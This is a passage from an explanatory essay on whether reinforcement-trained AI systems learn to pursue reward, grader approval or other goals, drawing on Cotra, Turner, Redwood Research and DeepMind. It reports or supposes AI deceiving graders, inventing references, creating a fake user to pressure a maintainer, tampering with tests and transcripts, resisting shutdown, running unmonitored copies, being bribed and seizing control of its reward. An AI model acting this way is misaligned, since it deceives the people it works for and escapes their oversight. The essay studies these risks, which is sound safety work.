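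More generally, selection arguments can support different predictions about an AI system's motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that people who expect AI systems to want reward, to have a patchwork of habits or to have almost arbitrary long-term goals all justify their prediction by saying that a system with those motives would behave in a highly fit way. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them. A system that behaved like a fitness-seeker throughout training could therefore end up with different aims after thinking about why it wants a good score.

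### Christiano's statement of the worry

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, now holds a version of this worry about the method. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, public talks in Toronto hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Hinton described human feedback as a temporary fix because it gives a model an incentive to get a high score without teaching it to genuinely help people, and because models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

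Christiano's example came from the UK AI Security Institute's safety evaluation of an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, it created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. This is striking evidence that an agent can treat people as obstacles to a task, but weaker evidence about what training selects for, because the maintainer was not grading the agent. An agent that cared only about finishing the challenge could have done the same.

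Christiano's estimates of takeover risk are much higher than Cotra's argument alone would justify. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", by which he means AI systems pursuing goals of their own that people can no longer stop. He put the chance at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These numbers also reflect his views on how quickly AI is advancing and how poorly AI companies protect their models from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was speaking as a private citizen.

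According to Patel, Christiano also thinks that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He has doubts about later models because he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

### Do graders' mistakes teach a general lesson?

The strongest objection to the selection argument is that "do what the graders meant" also fits nearly all the data. If the manager gives an accurate report a 9 and a careless one a 3, a system that aims at accuracy gets the same scores as one that aims at the manager's approval. Pre-training text also contains many examples of people following instructions in good faith, so a language model doesn't have to learn that idea from scratch. Graders' mistakes may be rare by comparison, and when graders disagree, their errors may cancel out.

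A related objection, which Cotra had heard from others, is that honesty or obedience might be an especially simple strategy for a network to learn, so training might prefer it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She answered that it is dangerous to bet on training being powerful enough to produce a transformative system yet weak enough to favour good behaviour that predictably earns less. Her answer is a good reason not to rely on the objection, but it doesn't show that the objection is wrong.

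A more direct reply is that some errors are systematic, and training reinforces them whenever they raise the score. Suppose every manager wrongly believes heat pumps fail in cold weather, and this affects 3% of reports. On those reports, repeating the error earns one point more than correcting it. With β at 0.5 and a starting model equally likely to do either, as before, Lambert's formula gives a solved policy that repeats the error about seven times as often as it corrects it. The other 97% of reports don't dilute this effect, because the formula treats each prompt separately. In a training run with 31,000 prompts, as InstructGPT had, the error would affect 930 of them.

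Inconsistent errors have a weaker effect. If 60% of managers underrate heat pumps and 40% overrate them by the same amount, the average advantage of criticising heat pumps falls from one point to 0.2. The solved policy then criticises them only about one and a half times as often as it praises them, and with an even split it has no preference. The objection is right to this extent. However, if the prompt reveals which manager will read the report, the full sevenfold preference returns, in favour of whatever that manager believes. Disagreement among graders therefore weakens fixed habits, but training still favours a system that can tell them apart.

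These figures describe the exact solution, which real training only approximates. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns about accuracy from the other 97% of reports may carry over to the reports about heat pumps. Training can also strengthen only what the system tries, so if the assistant never writes the false claim, it never receives the extra point that would reinforce it.

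Even where training reinforces an error, the system might learn to aim at approval in general, or it might keep aiming at accuracy and learn one exception, to avoid praising heat pumps. Both systems would earn the same reward in training. The reply therefore shows that training can corrupt honest behaviour in particular places, but not that the system will replace its aim of accuracy with a desire to please its graders.

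Whether a system learns to do honest work with some exceptions or to predict the grader depends partly on how many unrelated errors the graders make. A system trained on a handful of tasks might need only a few exceptions, such as writing at greater length and agreeing with the user. A system trained on thousands of tasks, with many kinds of grader, might need so many exceptions that predicting the grader becomes simpler than storing them all. Cotra emphasises diverse tasks, which favour the second possibility. But diverse tasks also provide many more examples in which the graders wanted honest work and rewarded it, and no one can tell from the reward which general rule will be simpler for a network to learn.

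The two aims can also blend. Redwood Research describes a system that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe, through training, that users want whatever earns reward. It would act like a reward-seeker in most situations, but might behave better if someone convinced it that the user didn't want the rewarded behaviour.

The order in which a system learns things may matter too. Cotra accepts that a drive to help people would raise Alex's reward early in training, before Alex understands its situation. She argues that later training would keep selecting against this drive wherever honest help scores worse. If the drive survived, it would be because Alex had learned to act exactly as a reward-maximiser would, lying and manipulating where that raised its reward. Many other goals could survive in the same way, so Cotra sees no particular reason to expect the helpful one. A defender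 of the objection can answer that an early drive has a large advantage if the later corrections are few and narrow. Cotra's argument therefore requires corrections frequent and varied enough to overcome that advantage.

The good behaviour of existing models does not settle whether training selects for systems that pursue their score. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", as the objection would predict, though he remained very worried about future ones. But Cotra had warned that researchers might train out one bad behaviour after another until they stopped finding any, and that they would see this same pattern whether their models had learned to behave well or to anticipate the tests. The two explanations predict different behaviour only where what graders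 approve of differs from what they intend in a way that training has not already covered.

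## The case that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal

Cotra infers what a trained system will pursue from the behaviour that training favours. Alex Turner rejects that inference. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations inside a network led to it, so a trained system will desire reward only if thoughts about reward were already helping to produce its behaviour.

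### What a reward does to a network

The essay is about policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest of them, each update changes the network's weights by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, and π(a | s) for the probability that the network gave to the action it took, a, in situation s. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. G is the return, which only determines how far to move them. The network doesn't have to observe or represent the return.

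Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm, so the resulting update strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these updates. Pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to do so, but the robot has no existing tendency to seek updates, so it has no reason to start.

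A robot whose goal is clean floors may even have a reason to avoid the button, because it can predict that pressing it would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects the floors. Turner expects most learned goals to discourage tampering in this way, and gives a similar explanation for why people are reluctant to take very rewarding drugs. They care about other things and don't want to stop caring about them.

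Some textbook theorems appear to contradict this by proving that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. They require a degree of exploration that would quickly destroy a real robot, and a system can't receive the reward for tampering if it never tries it.

The essay also answers the selection argument. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Redwood Research accepts this point, so the disagreement is over which motive a network is likely to learn.

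### The argument from timing

Turner's 2022 answer depended on the order in which a system learns things. Training can strengthen reward-seeking only in a system that already chooses some actions because they lead to reward. Early in training, the system has no concept of reward, so it has no reward-seeking to strengthen. By the time it understands how its training works, it has already acquired goals about the things it dealt with in training, such as rubbish or coins.

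People seem to start valuing their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, and learning about it rarely changes what they care about. Turner accepted that some people strongly value reward itself and many value it a little, so the analogy with people cannot rule out reward-seeking machines.

Readers of Turner's later work have disputed how far the analogy goes. One suspected that many people would stimulate their reward systems directly if they could do it reliably, and that they avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad long-term way to get reward. Another pointed to obesity, which spread as manufacturers made food more rewarding. Human behavior shows that a learner trained by something like reward can end up with other goals, but it is poor evidence about what such a learner would do with easy, safe access to its own reward, since hardly anyone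 has had it.

### An agent that learned to run right

The standard demonstration that a learned goal can differ from the reward uses a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places after training, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

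The reward matched the designers' intention, since both required the coin. The agents instead learned to move right, which had satisfied both throughout training. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, found that the coin mattered little. After training for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, its agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50% by running into it. The trained agent's small advantage may reflect only its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

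In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents came to treat a step towards the reward as a goal in its own right. They earned reward only for opening chests. This required keys, which were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

More varied training corrected the coin-running agents. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another group varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find it anywhere.

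Varying the coin's position separates the coin from the right-hand wall but not from the reward, so the goal "get the coin" still fits every training level. This weakens an argument that an opponent of Turner could make, that varied training eliminates one stand-in after another until only reward remains. To favour reward itself, training would also have to include cases where the agent got reward without the coin. Cotra's fallible graders would supply such cases.

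These agents are evidence that a correct reward can teach the wrong goal, but they are weaker evidence that reward itself cannot become a goal. They saw only the pixels of a game and had no way to learn what a reward was, whereas language models can read about rewards.

### Turner's reassessment in 2025

By late 2025, language models cheated on programming tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether the 2022 essay had been wrong. Turner replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025) that nearly all of this cheating is specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers into the code. The 2022 essay was about systems that try to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible value. As evidence that models rarely do this, Turner cites an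 Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never modified its own reward function.

A model's written reasoning does not establish whether reward is its goal either. Turner lists four readings of a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself. The original thesis, which Turner abbreviates as *Reward≠OT*, denied only the last. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then cheat on purpose, whereas older systems found exploits by accident. This is good evidence that the cheating is not blind habit, but it is consistent with at least three of Turner's four readings.

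Turner withdrew the timing argument as it applied to language models. In the 2022 essay, he had pictured a robot that learned from scratch, and he acknowledged that he had not analysed models with pre-training. A language model already understands reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

Turner gave two more reasons why direct reward optimisation seemed more likely than it had in 2022. Pre-training text contains the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward, and a model that regards itself as a clever AI system may behave that way. Giving language models particular priorities has also proved easier than Turner expected, and reward could be one of those priorities.

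Without the timing argument, the question becomes how often a model thinks about reward at the start of training, and how much this helps. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a toy model in which the expected reward on a task is

R = p · a + (1 − p) · b

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt, a is its average reward when it does, and b is its average reward when it doesn't. The toy model describes p through its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The rate at which R rises with the log-odds, and so the pressure to reason about reward more often, is p(1 − p)(a − b).

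Turner's original argument corresponds to p = 0, where the pressure is zero however large the advantage is. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the pressure is about 0.0004 when the model reasons about reward once in a thousand attempts, and 0.036 when it does so once in ten. Training also improves the model's ordinary skills, which raises b. If b reaches a before p has grown, the pressure disappears and the model never becomes a reward-seeker.

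In the post's simulations, reward-seeking prevailed more easily when training covered more environments, and it needed more environments when it was rarer at the start. These results assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills. Nobody has established either assumption for real training runs, and the post says its details shouldn't be taken too seriously. It also counts a model as a reward-seeker if it pursues reward only as a means, so even a confirmed result would not show that reward had become a system's primary goal.

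### Two predictions

Turner still expects that reinforcement learning will not produce a "reward optimizer" spontaneously. By this Turner means a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Two published predictions state what would count against this expectation. The first resolves "yes" if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system that meets three conditions:

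- Given a clear choice, it takes the increase in reward over the completed task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The other prediction requires the same result plus evidence that stories about AI did not cause it. Researchers could replicate the behaviour in a model trained without any text about AI, or show that it persists after they reliably remove stereotypes about misbehaving AI systems. A credible analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also be sufficient evidence.

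*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that a model increasingly followed what it believed its grader preferred as training went on. But following a grader's preferences does not interfere with the reward signal.

The condition about the reward signal is also hard to apply when the grader is a person. If the heating assistant invents a reference to impress the manager, it deceives the process that assigns its reward, but it may only want its report accepted. A reader of the 2025 post raised a similar case, in which a model asked to make a program faster changed the timer to always show zero. Another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, but acknowledged that some cases would be borderline. The prediction therefore depends heavily on its other test, the choice between reward and a completed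 task.

### Wanting to have solved the task

One reader replied to the 2025 post with a position between the two sides. On this view, models such as o3 really do want to "solve the task", and sometimes pursue it in strange ways that training never specifically rewarded. Their idea of solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, since it can include tampering with the tests. The reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thought its drive to solve tasks was probably limited to certain kinds of programming work. But if that drive grew stronger in later models, it could make them unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward-maximiser.

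This position fits the coding evidence better than a pure desire for reward or unconnected habits. Habits don't easily explain exploits that are new to the model, and a desire for reward doesn't explain why models also cheat when working for customers, where no reward is available. But the position is hard to test because people can define "the task" to fit whatever a model does.

Another reader asked whether it matters if a system wants reward or games its tasks, since the two would behave alike unless they had a chance to overwrite the reward. For the heating assistant, the answer depends on which link in the feedback chain is involved.

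| What the assistant wants | Would it invent a reference? | Would it alter the score in the database? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate comparison | No | Only to stop training from changing its aims |
| A report that the manager accepts | Yes, if the manager is unlikely to check | Only to stop training from changing its aims |
| A high score | Yes, if the manager is unlikely to check | Yes, if it can do so safely |

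Securing the database therefore matters most if the assistant wants a high score, while the company needs a manager who checks references if the assistant wants acceptance.

The qualification in the last column comes from Turner's own reasoning. A system that avoids the reward button to protect its goals may also want to control the button, so that nobody else can use it to change those goals. The 2022 essay credits this point to Quintin Pope and classifies the behaviour as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. To reason this way, a system needs to care about the future and understand its training, but it doesn't need to want reward.

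### Planners with other goals, and reward-maximisers by design

A system with several learned goals can still plan, and its plans can use paths that nobody intended. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, some messy combinations of narrow motives would lead a system to behave much the same after training as during it, while others would lead it to attempt a takeover when it had the opportunity. If Turner is right, then, a trained system's aims are harder to predict but no safer.

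Critics also dispute how much the update formula establishes, because the network it trains may learn to track reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left, and keeps choosing left if the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever. But if the same update rule trains a network that receives a record of its recent rewards, and the reward switches levers many times during training, that network can learn to try the other lever after a few failures, even with its weights frozen. A language model doesn't normally see its reward, but it often sees test results and users' reactions, so it could learn to track those instead.

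Developers can also build reward-maximisers directly. A system that generates a hundred answers and returns the one its reward model scores highest is optimising that score, whatever goals the network inside it has. Turner never denied this, and suggests that one could probably train a language model to prioritise reward by telling it to do so and training it on the results. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please graders to check their measurement, and Anthropic trained one to exploit the biases of reward models, then tested it on five biases held out of training. These models show only that a network can learn to seek reward, whereas Turner's predictions concern how often ordinary training produces that disposition.

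### What remains of the four premises

Turner's case is strongest against the most literal version of the first premise, that a system trained on reward will pursue reward itself. The update rule doesn't imply this, and the coin-running agents show that training can produce other goals even when the reward is correct. Whether language models learn to pursue reward is now an empirical question, since Turner has given up the argument that this could hardly begin to happen.

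However, the first premise also covers aims such as passing the tests or winning the grader's approval, and Turner's argument gives little reason to doubt that training can produce them. A model that thinks about tests while it earns reward can learn to care about tests, just as the robot learned to care about rubbish.

In withdrawing the timing argument, Turner accepts that language models begin reinforcement learning with some knowledge of how feedback works, which supports the second premise. The third premise concerns the paths that exist around a system, and those exist whatever the system's motives are. The fourth premise needs rewording, because a path now has to serve the learned goal better than honest work does, regardless of how the path affects the score. Editing the tests can still meet that condition for a model whose learned goal is to make its code pass, even if the model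 would never alter the stored reward.

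## The claim that the designers are not the target

A system that wants a high score, an accepted report or a passing test need not want anything bad to happen to the people who trained it. Researchers who expect such systems to game their feedback often add that the designers are not the target. That can mean three different things:

- The system bears its designers no ill will.
- It has no goal that concerns them at all.
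- It affects them only by accident.

Ordinary training doesn't reward a system for harming its graders as such, so it is easy to accept that the system has no ill will. Whether it has a goal that concerns its designers depends on what it learned. An assistant whose goal is a high number in the database has no such goal, but one whose goal is the manager's approval does. A system with neither ill will nor a goal about its designers may still affect them in ways that aren't accidental. A student who copies from a neighbour in an exam may like the teacher and have no goal concerning them, but will still wait until the teacher looks away.

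### Ends, means and side effects

The student needs the teacher's inattention as a means. An agent wants an end for its own sake and brings about a means because it leads to that end. A side effect is something the agent causes but does not need.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turned this distinction into a causal test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. They applied the test to the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one man. A person who pulls the lever to save the five would have pulled it even if the man were going to survive, so his death is a side effect. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one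 and the trolley stops only because it hits the man, so whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the test and applied it to AI systems. In simplified form, an agent that chose action a over action a′ intended outcome o if

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o fixed as a would have left it]

where U is the agent's utility. If guaranteeing the outcome makes the alternative at least as good, the outcome was the agent's reason for choosing a. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to collect it. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. The full definition also covers agents that need several reasons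 to act, and it looks for the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test, which keeps side effects out.

Suppose the heating assistant cannot find one supplier's price. If it admits this, the manager accepts the report 30% of the time. If it invents one, the manager believes the price and accepts the report 80% of the time. An accepted report scores 1 and a rejected report scores 0.

| Fixed in advance | Expected score if it admits the gap | Expected score if it invents a price | Reason to invent a price? |
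|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| The manager's belief in the price | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| The company's overpayment for heating | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes |

In the middle row, the manager believes the invented price whenever inventing it would have worked, whatever the assistant writes. The assistant then gains nothing by inventing a price, which shows that it intends the manager's false belief. The overpayment is a side effect, and the false belief is only a means to the score, because the assistant would have no further use for the belief if the score were fixed.

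This analysis fits the causal diagrams used to study incentives. Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for an instrumental control incentive also applies to intention. The incentive concerns what an agent could gain by influencing a variable, while intention concerns why the agent acted as it did.

The difference between means and side effects matters for preventing the harm. The assistant has no reason to respond if the purchasing department gets the overpayment refunded, but it loses acceptances if the manager starts calling suppliers to check prices. A capable planner will then look for another way to be believed, or return to honest work if that now earns more acceptances.

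### When "by accident" is the right description

Some systems affect their graders by accident. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. So an assistant that adds charts out of habit, and has no representation of managers, doesn't intend to impress them.

A planner with a better world model causes fewer accidents of this kind. If it correctly predicts the overpayment, the overpayment isn't an accident in the everyday sense, even though the planner gains nothing from it. Some legal definitions count an almost certain side effect as intended and call this indirect intent. Ward and colleagues' test deliberately excludes such effects, so an effect can be unintended in their sense even if the planner fully foresaw it.

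The result also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. In the loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the person at the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him, provided the hit and the death are separate variables. If one variable covers both, the person intends the death. A defender of the accident claim could likewise treat the manager's belief in the price and the falsity of that belief as separate variables, and argue that the assistant needs only the belief. That is correct, but it helps the manager little, because when the price is made up, the assistant cannot get the manager to believe it without creating a false belief, and it still chooses its words for their effect on the manager.

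A real system's intentions are harder to establish, because nobody can read its utility off a diagram. Ward and colleagues suggest testing for intent by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the system changes its behaviour. They gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the goal of making a user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards "monkey" first.

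The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence drew the model's attention to what the text was for. Researchers can fix an outcome for a language model only by changing its prompt, which may change other things too.

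### Older statements of indifference

Warnings about indifferent machines predate today's language models. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote that an AI would neither hate nor love people, but could use their atoms for something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that turns everything it can into paperclips. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, Bostrom doesn't believe this will happen, and meant to illustrate the danger of creating superintelligent machines without knowing how to program them safely.

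The deaths in these stories are side effects by the causal test, since the machine would take the atoms even if everyone were going to die anyway. The absence of ill will doesn't protect people, because a system with no goal about them has no reason to spare them. Ward and colleagues give a milder example, a recommender system whose only objective is to increase the time users spend watching. It does equally well by showing people what they like or by showing them something addictive.

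The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of a machine that acts against people on purpose. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without a built-in wish to survive. In Ward and colleagues' analysis, the robot intends to resist being switched off just as it intends to get the beans and work the espresso machine. It would not resist if it were certain to stay on.

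A robot sent to fetch coffee will interfere with its off switch only if it understands what the switch does, is able to interfere with it, and cares more about the coffee than about obeying the person at the switch. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives some reason to expect similar behaviour from trained systems. It considers the set of goals consistent with an agent's rewards in training, and assumes that the agent learned one of them. It then proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown if given the choice in a new situation. The proof doesn't cover a system that learned habits instead of a goal.

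### How this differs from scheming

Schemers and reward-seekers can both mislead their designers without hating them, because the designers' false beliefs are a means to another end. A schemer misleads them to protect its long-term aim. Redwood Research describes the classic schemer as an intelligent adversary with unified motives, whose aims require control of the whole world's resources. A reward-seeker aims for a good result on its current episode, and has no reason to deceive anyone who cannot affect that result.

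Redwood Research proposes an experiment, the "honest test", that uses this difference. Developers offer a system full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and tell it the truth about the offer. A pure reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even if it expected the developers to withdraw it as a result. A schemer would decline, to protect its chance of acting later.

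The test works only if the system believes the offer, and a system that has met many artificial temptations in training has good reason to doubt it. A fitness-seeker that wants to be deployed would also decline the offer. Such a system is close to being a schemer, because it hides its misbehaviour to avoid being replaced. Redwood distinguishes the two mainly by how far ahead they look. A system that wants to be deployed cares about its influence through that deployment, while a schemer may care about influence decades later.

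### Reasons to expect less danger

According to Redwood, many fitness-seekers would be easy to satisfy. The company loses almost nothing by giving the assistant a 10, so developers could promise a system most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. This would give the system less reason to work against them, but it requires that the system's wants be limited and that it trust the developers to keep their promise. A system that wants to do the most important work in deployment would be harder to satisfy.

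Separate running copies of a fitness-seeker also tend not to share a goal. Each copy of a reward-seeker seeks reward for its own episode, so if the company uses one copy to check another's reports, the checker gains by exposing an invented price. This protection lasts only while people can confirm the accusation, because a checker has no reason to report subtle misconduct if it expects no reward for doing so. It also depends on episodes being small. Copies that receive a joint reward share a goal, and a system that treats its whole deployment as one episode has far more room for ambitious plans.

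Copies may also be less selfish than this reasoning assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get a passing score on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' stated reasons for tampering with transcripts concerned the automated scorer, not people, but that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

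Redwood's remaining reason is that people would probably notice the misbehaviour early. A reward-seeker has only the current episode in which to get its reward, so it can't wait for years as a schemer can, and it may not care if someone catches it afterwards. Noticing early helps only if developers respond well. Redwood points out that competing companies may have to choose between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind their competitors. Training against the signs may favour systems that conceal them, including schemers.

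### Why a secure reward always has a use for more energy

Cohen and colleagues are much less reassuring about agents that plan over a long future. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent that has learned to control what its reward camera sees will keep trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans will damage the camera. In the University of Oxford's summary, Cohen describes the result as "an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors".

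Suppose each unit of energy halves the remaining risk of losing the signal. Ten units leave a risk of about 0.1%, and an eleventh reduces it to about 0.05%. The gain is tiny, but the agent has no better use for the energy, so it takes the eleventh unit and then a twelfth. It stops only if taking more would have some drawback for the agent.

Conflict with people could put the agent's signal at greater risk. An agent with a 0.1% risk of losing its signal would be foolish to start a fight that it had a 1% chance of losing. The argument therefore depends on Cohen's two assumptions about the agent's power to take over. It also depends on the agent having a long horizon and never being satisfied. An assistant that cares only about today's grade gains almost nothing from protection against asteroids. This explains how Redwood can think many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with few resources,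 while Cohen and colleagues expect agents to want unlimited energy.

In this argument, the agent could harm people without any ill will. It could stop them from removing whatever it has put in front of its camera, as a means of protecting its reward. It could also take energy that they need to grow food, in which case their starvation would be a side effect.

### Redwood's four routes to catastrophe

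Redwood expects that even systems that are easy to satisfy could lead to people losing control, and describes four ways this might happen. Only one requires the system to seize power in pursuit of its original goal.

The most immediate danger is work that only looks good, which Redwood calls "Potemkin work". A fitness-seeker tries to do well only where someone might check. Developers can check capabilities research with experiments and benchmarks, but safety research and strategy are much harder to check. A company that hands both kinds of work to AI could make rapid progress on capabilities while trusting its safety plans much more than it should.

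This can happen only if developers rely on AI for important work they cannot judge. The AI doesn't need to be able to take over, or to care about anything beyond its next score. Redwood adds that a model may also do such work badly because it never received useful feedback on it, so poor safety research doesn't prove fitness-seeking. If safety depends mainly on slowing AI development and giving human researchers more time, poor AI work might even help by delaying progress.

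A system's motives may also change while it is in use. A system that aims to maximise reward has little to guide it when it has strong evidence that nobody is scoring it, so it might start to reflect on what else to pursue. A very ambitious task or the need to hide an earlier deception could also push one copy towards a larger goal. That copy might then spread the goal to others through shared memory, messages or code. As an example of a trait spreading in a similar way, Redwood cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X.

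Only one copy has to acquire the ambitious goal, but the copies must be able to communicate, and others must adopt the goal. The spread of a chatbot's nickname for itself is weak evidence that a long-term plan would spread as easily. Still, if motives can change in this way, tests before deployment cannot show that a system will remain indifferent to its designers.

A system that takes few resources to satisfy is also easy to bribe. A hostile person or another AI could promise it a high reward for helping them take power from the developers. The system would have to value rewards from outsiders and believe the promise. Redwood thinks such a promise would probably be credible if the adversary looked capable of winning, because rewarding the system afterwards would take so little. Redwood also finds it plausible, though quite uncertain, that a system would help an adversary that had never contacted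 it, in the hope of a reward later. Developers could respond by keeping their own promises to AI systems and by training them to respond only to the developers' incentives.

Finally, a system might take control of its score by force. People may be willing to give it a high score, but they are unpredictable, and a sufficiently capable system might get one more reliably by controlling the score itself. This requires much greater capability than misleading a manager does. The system also needs enough actions within one episode to carry out a takeover, or a way for selfish copies to cooperate. Redwood shares some of the scepticism that such a modest goal would lead a system to take over the world, and has doubts about whether systems that capable would still be fitness-seekers.

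A less capable system might begin by running unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers, perhaps just to explore its surroundings. Those copies could then think at length about what to do next. Redwood argues that they would have a reason to keep hiding what they had done, because the developers might discover and stop them, and that their aims could become more hostile while they hid it.

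## The case that unwanted paths can be removed from the objective

Most of the dangers Redwood describes begin with a system that gains something by misleading its graders or controlling its score. Developers can guard the score more closely, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, would rather redesign the objective so that tampering gains the agent nothing. The agent keeps its full world model, so it may know exactly how to alter its reward and still have no reason to, like the planner that understood the manager's blind spots but wanted a correct report.

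In a causal diagram, this means removing an arrow from the path that runs from the agent's decision through the reward process to its utility. The main proposals differ in which arrow they remove.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary reward-maximiser compares plans by the reward it will receive, so it counts any extra reward it would get by rewriting its reward function. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent predicts the state of the world under each plan and scores it with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that could change any part of their own code.

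In the world of rocks and diamonds, suppose the diamond number is +1 and the rock number is −1, as the designers intend. An ordinary agent gets 1 for collecting a diamond, but 2 if it also changes the rock number to +1 and collects a rock. Under today's reward function, the second plan is worth only 1 − 1 = 0, so an agent that judges plans by that function collects the diamond and leaves the rock number alone. In the diagram, there is no longer an arrow from tomorrow's reward function to the utility. Today's function still affects the utility, but no action can change it.

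In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in a small grid where the agent could push a word to change which objects earned reward. The ordinary agent learned to tamper and received more reward, while the redesigned agent did much better at the intended task of collecting diamonds.

If the current reward function is wrong, however, the agent may protect it. Suppose the function rewards collecting rocks, and the user is about to change it to reward diamonds instead. An agent that foresees collecting diamonds after the change has a reason to avoid the user, because the current function gives no reward for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by making the agent plan as if the current function will never change. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user, but it also has no reason to protect a correct function from accidents.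 Their proof requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

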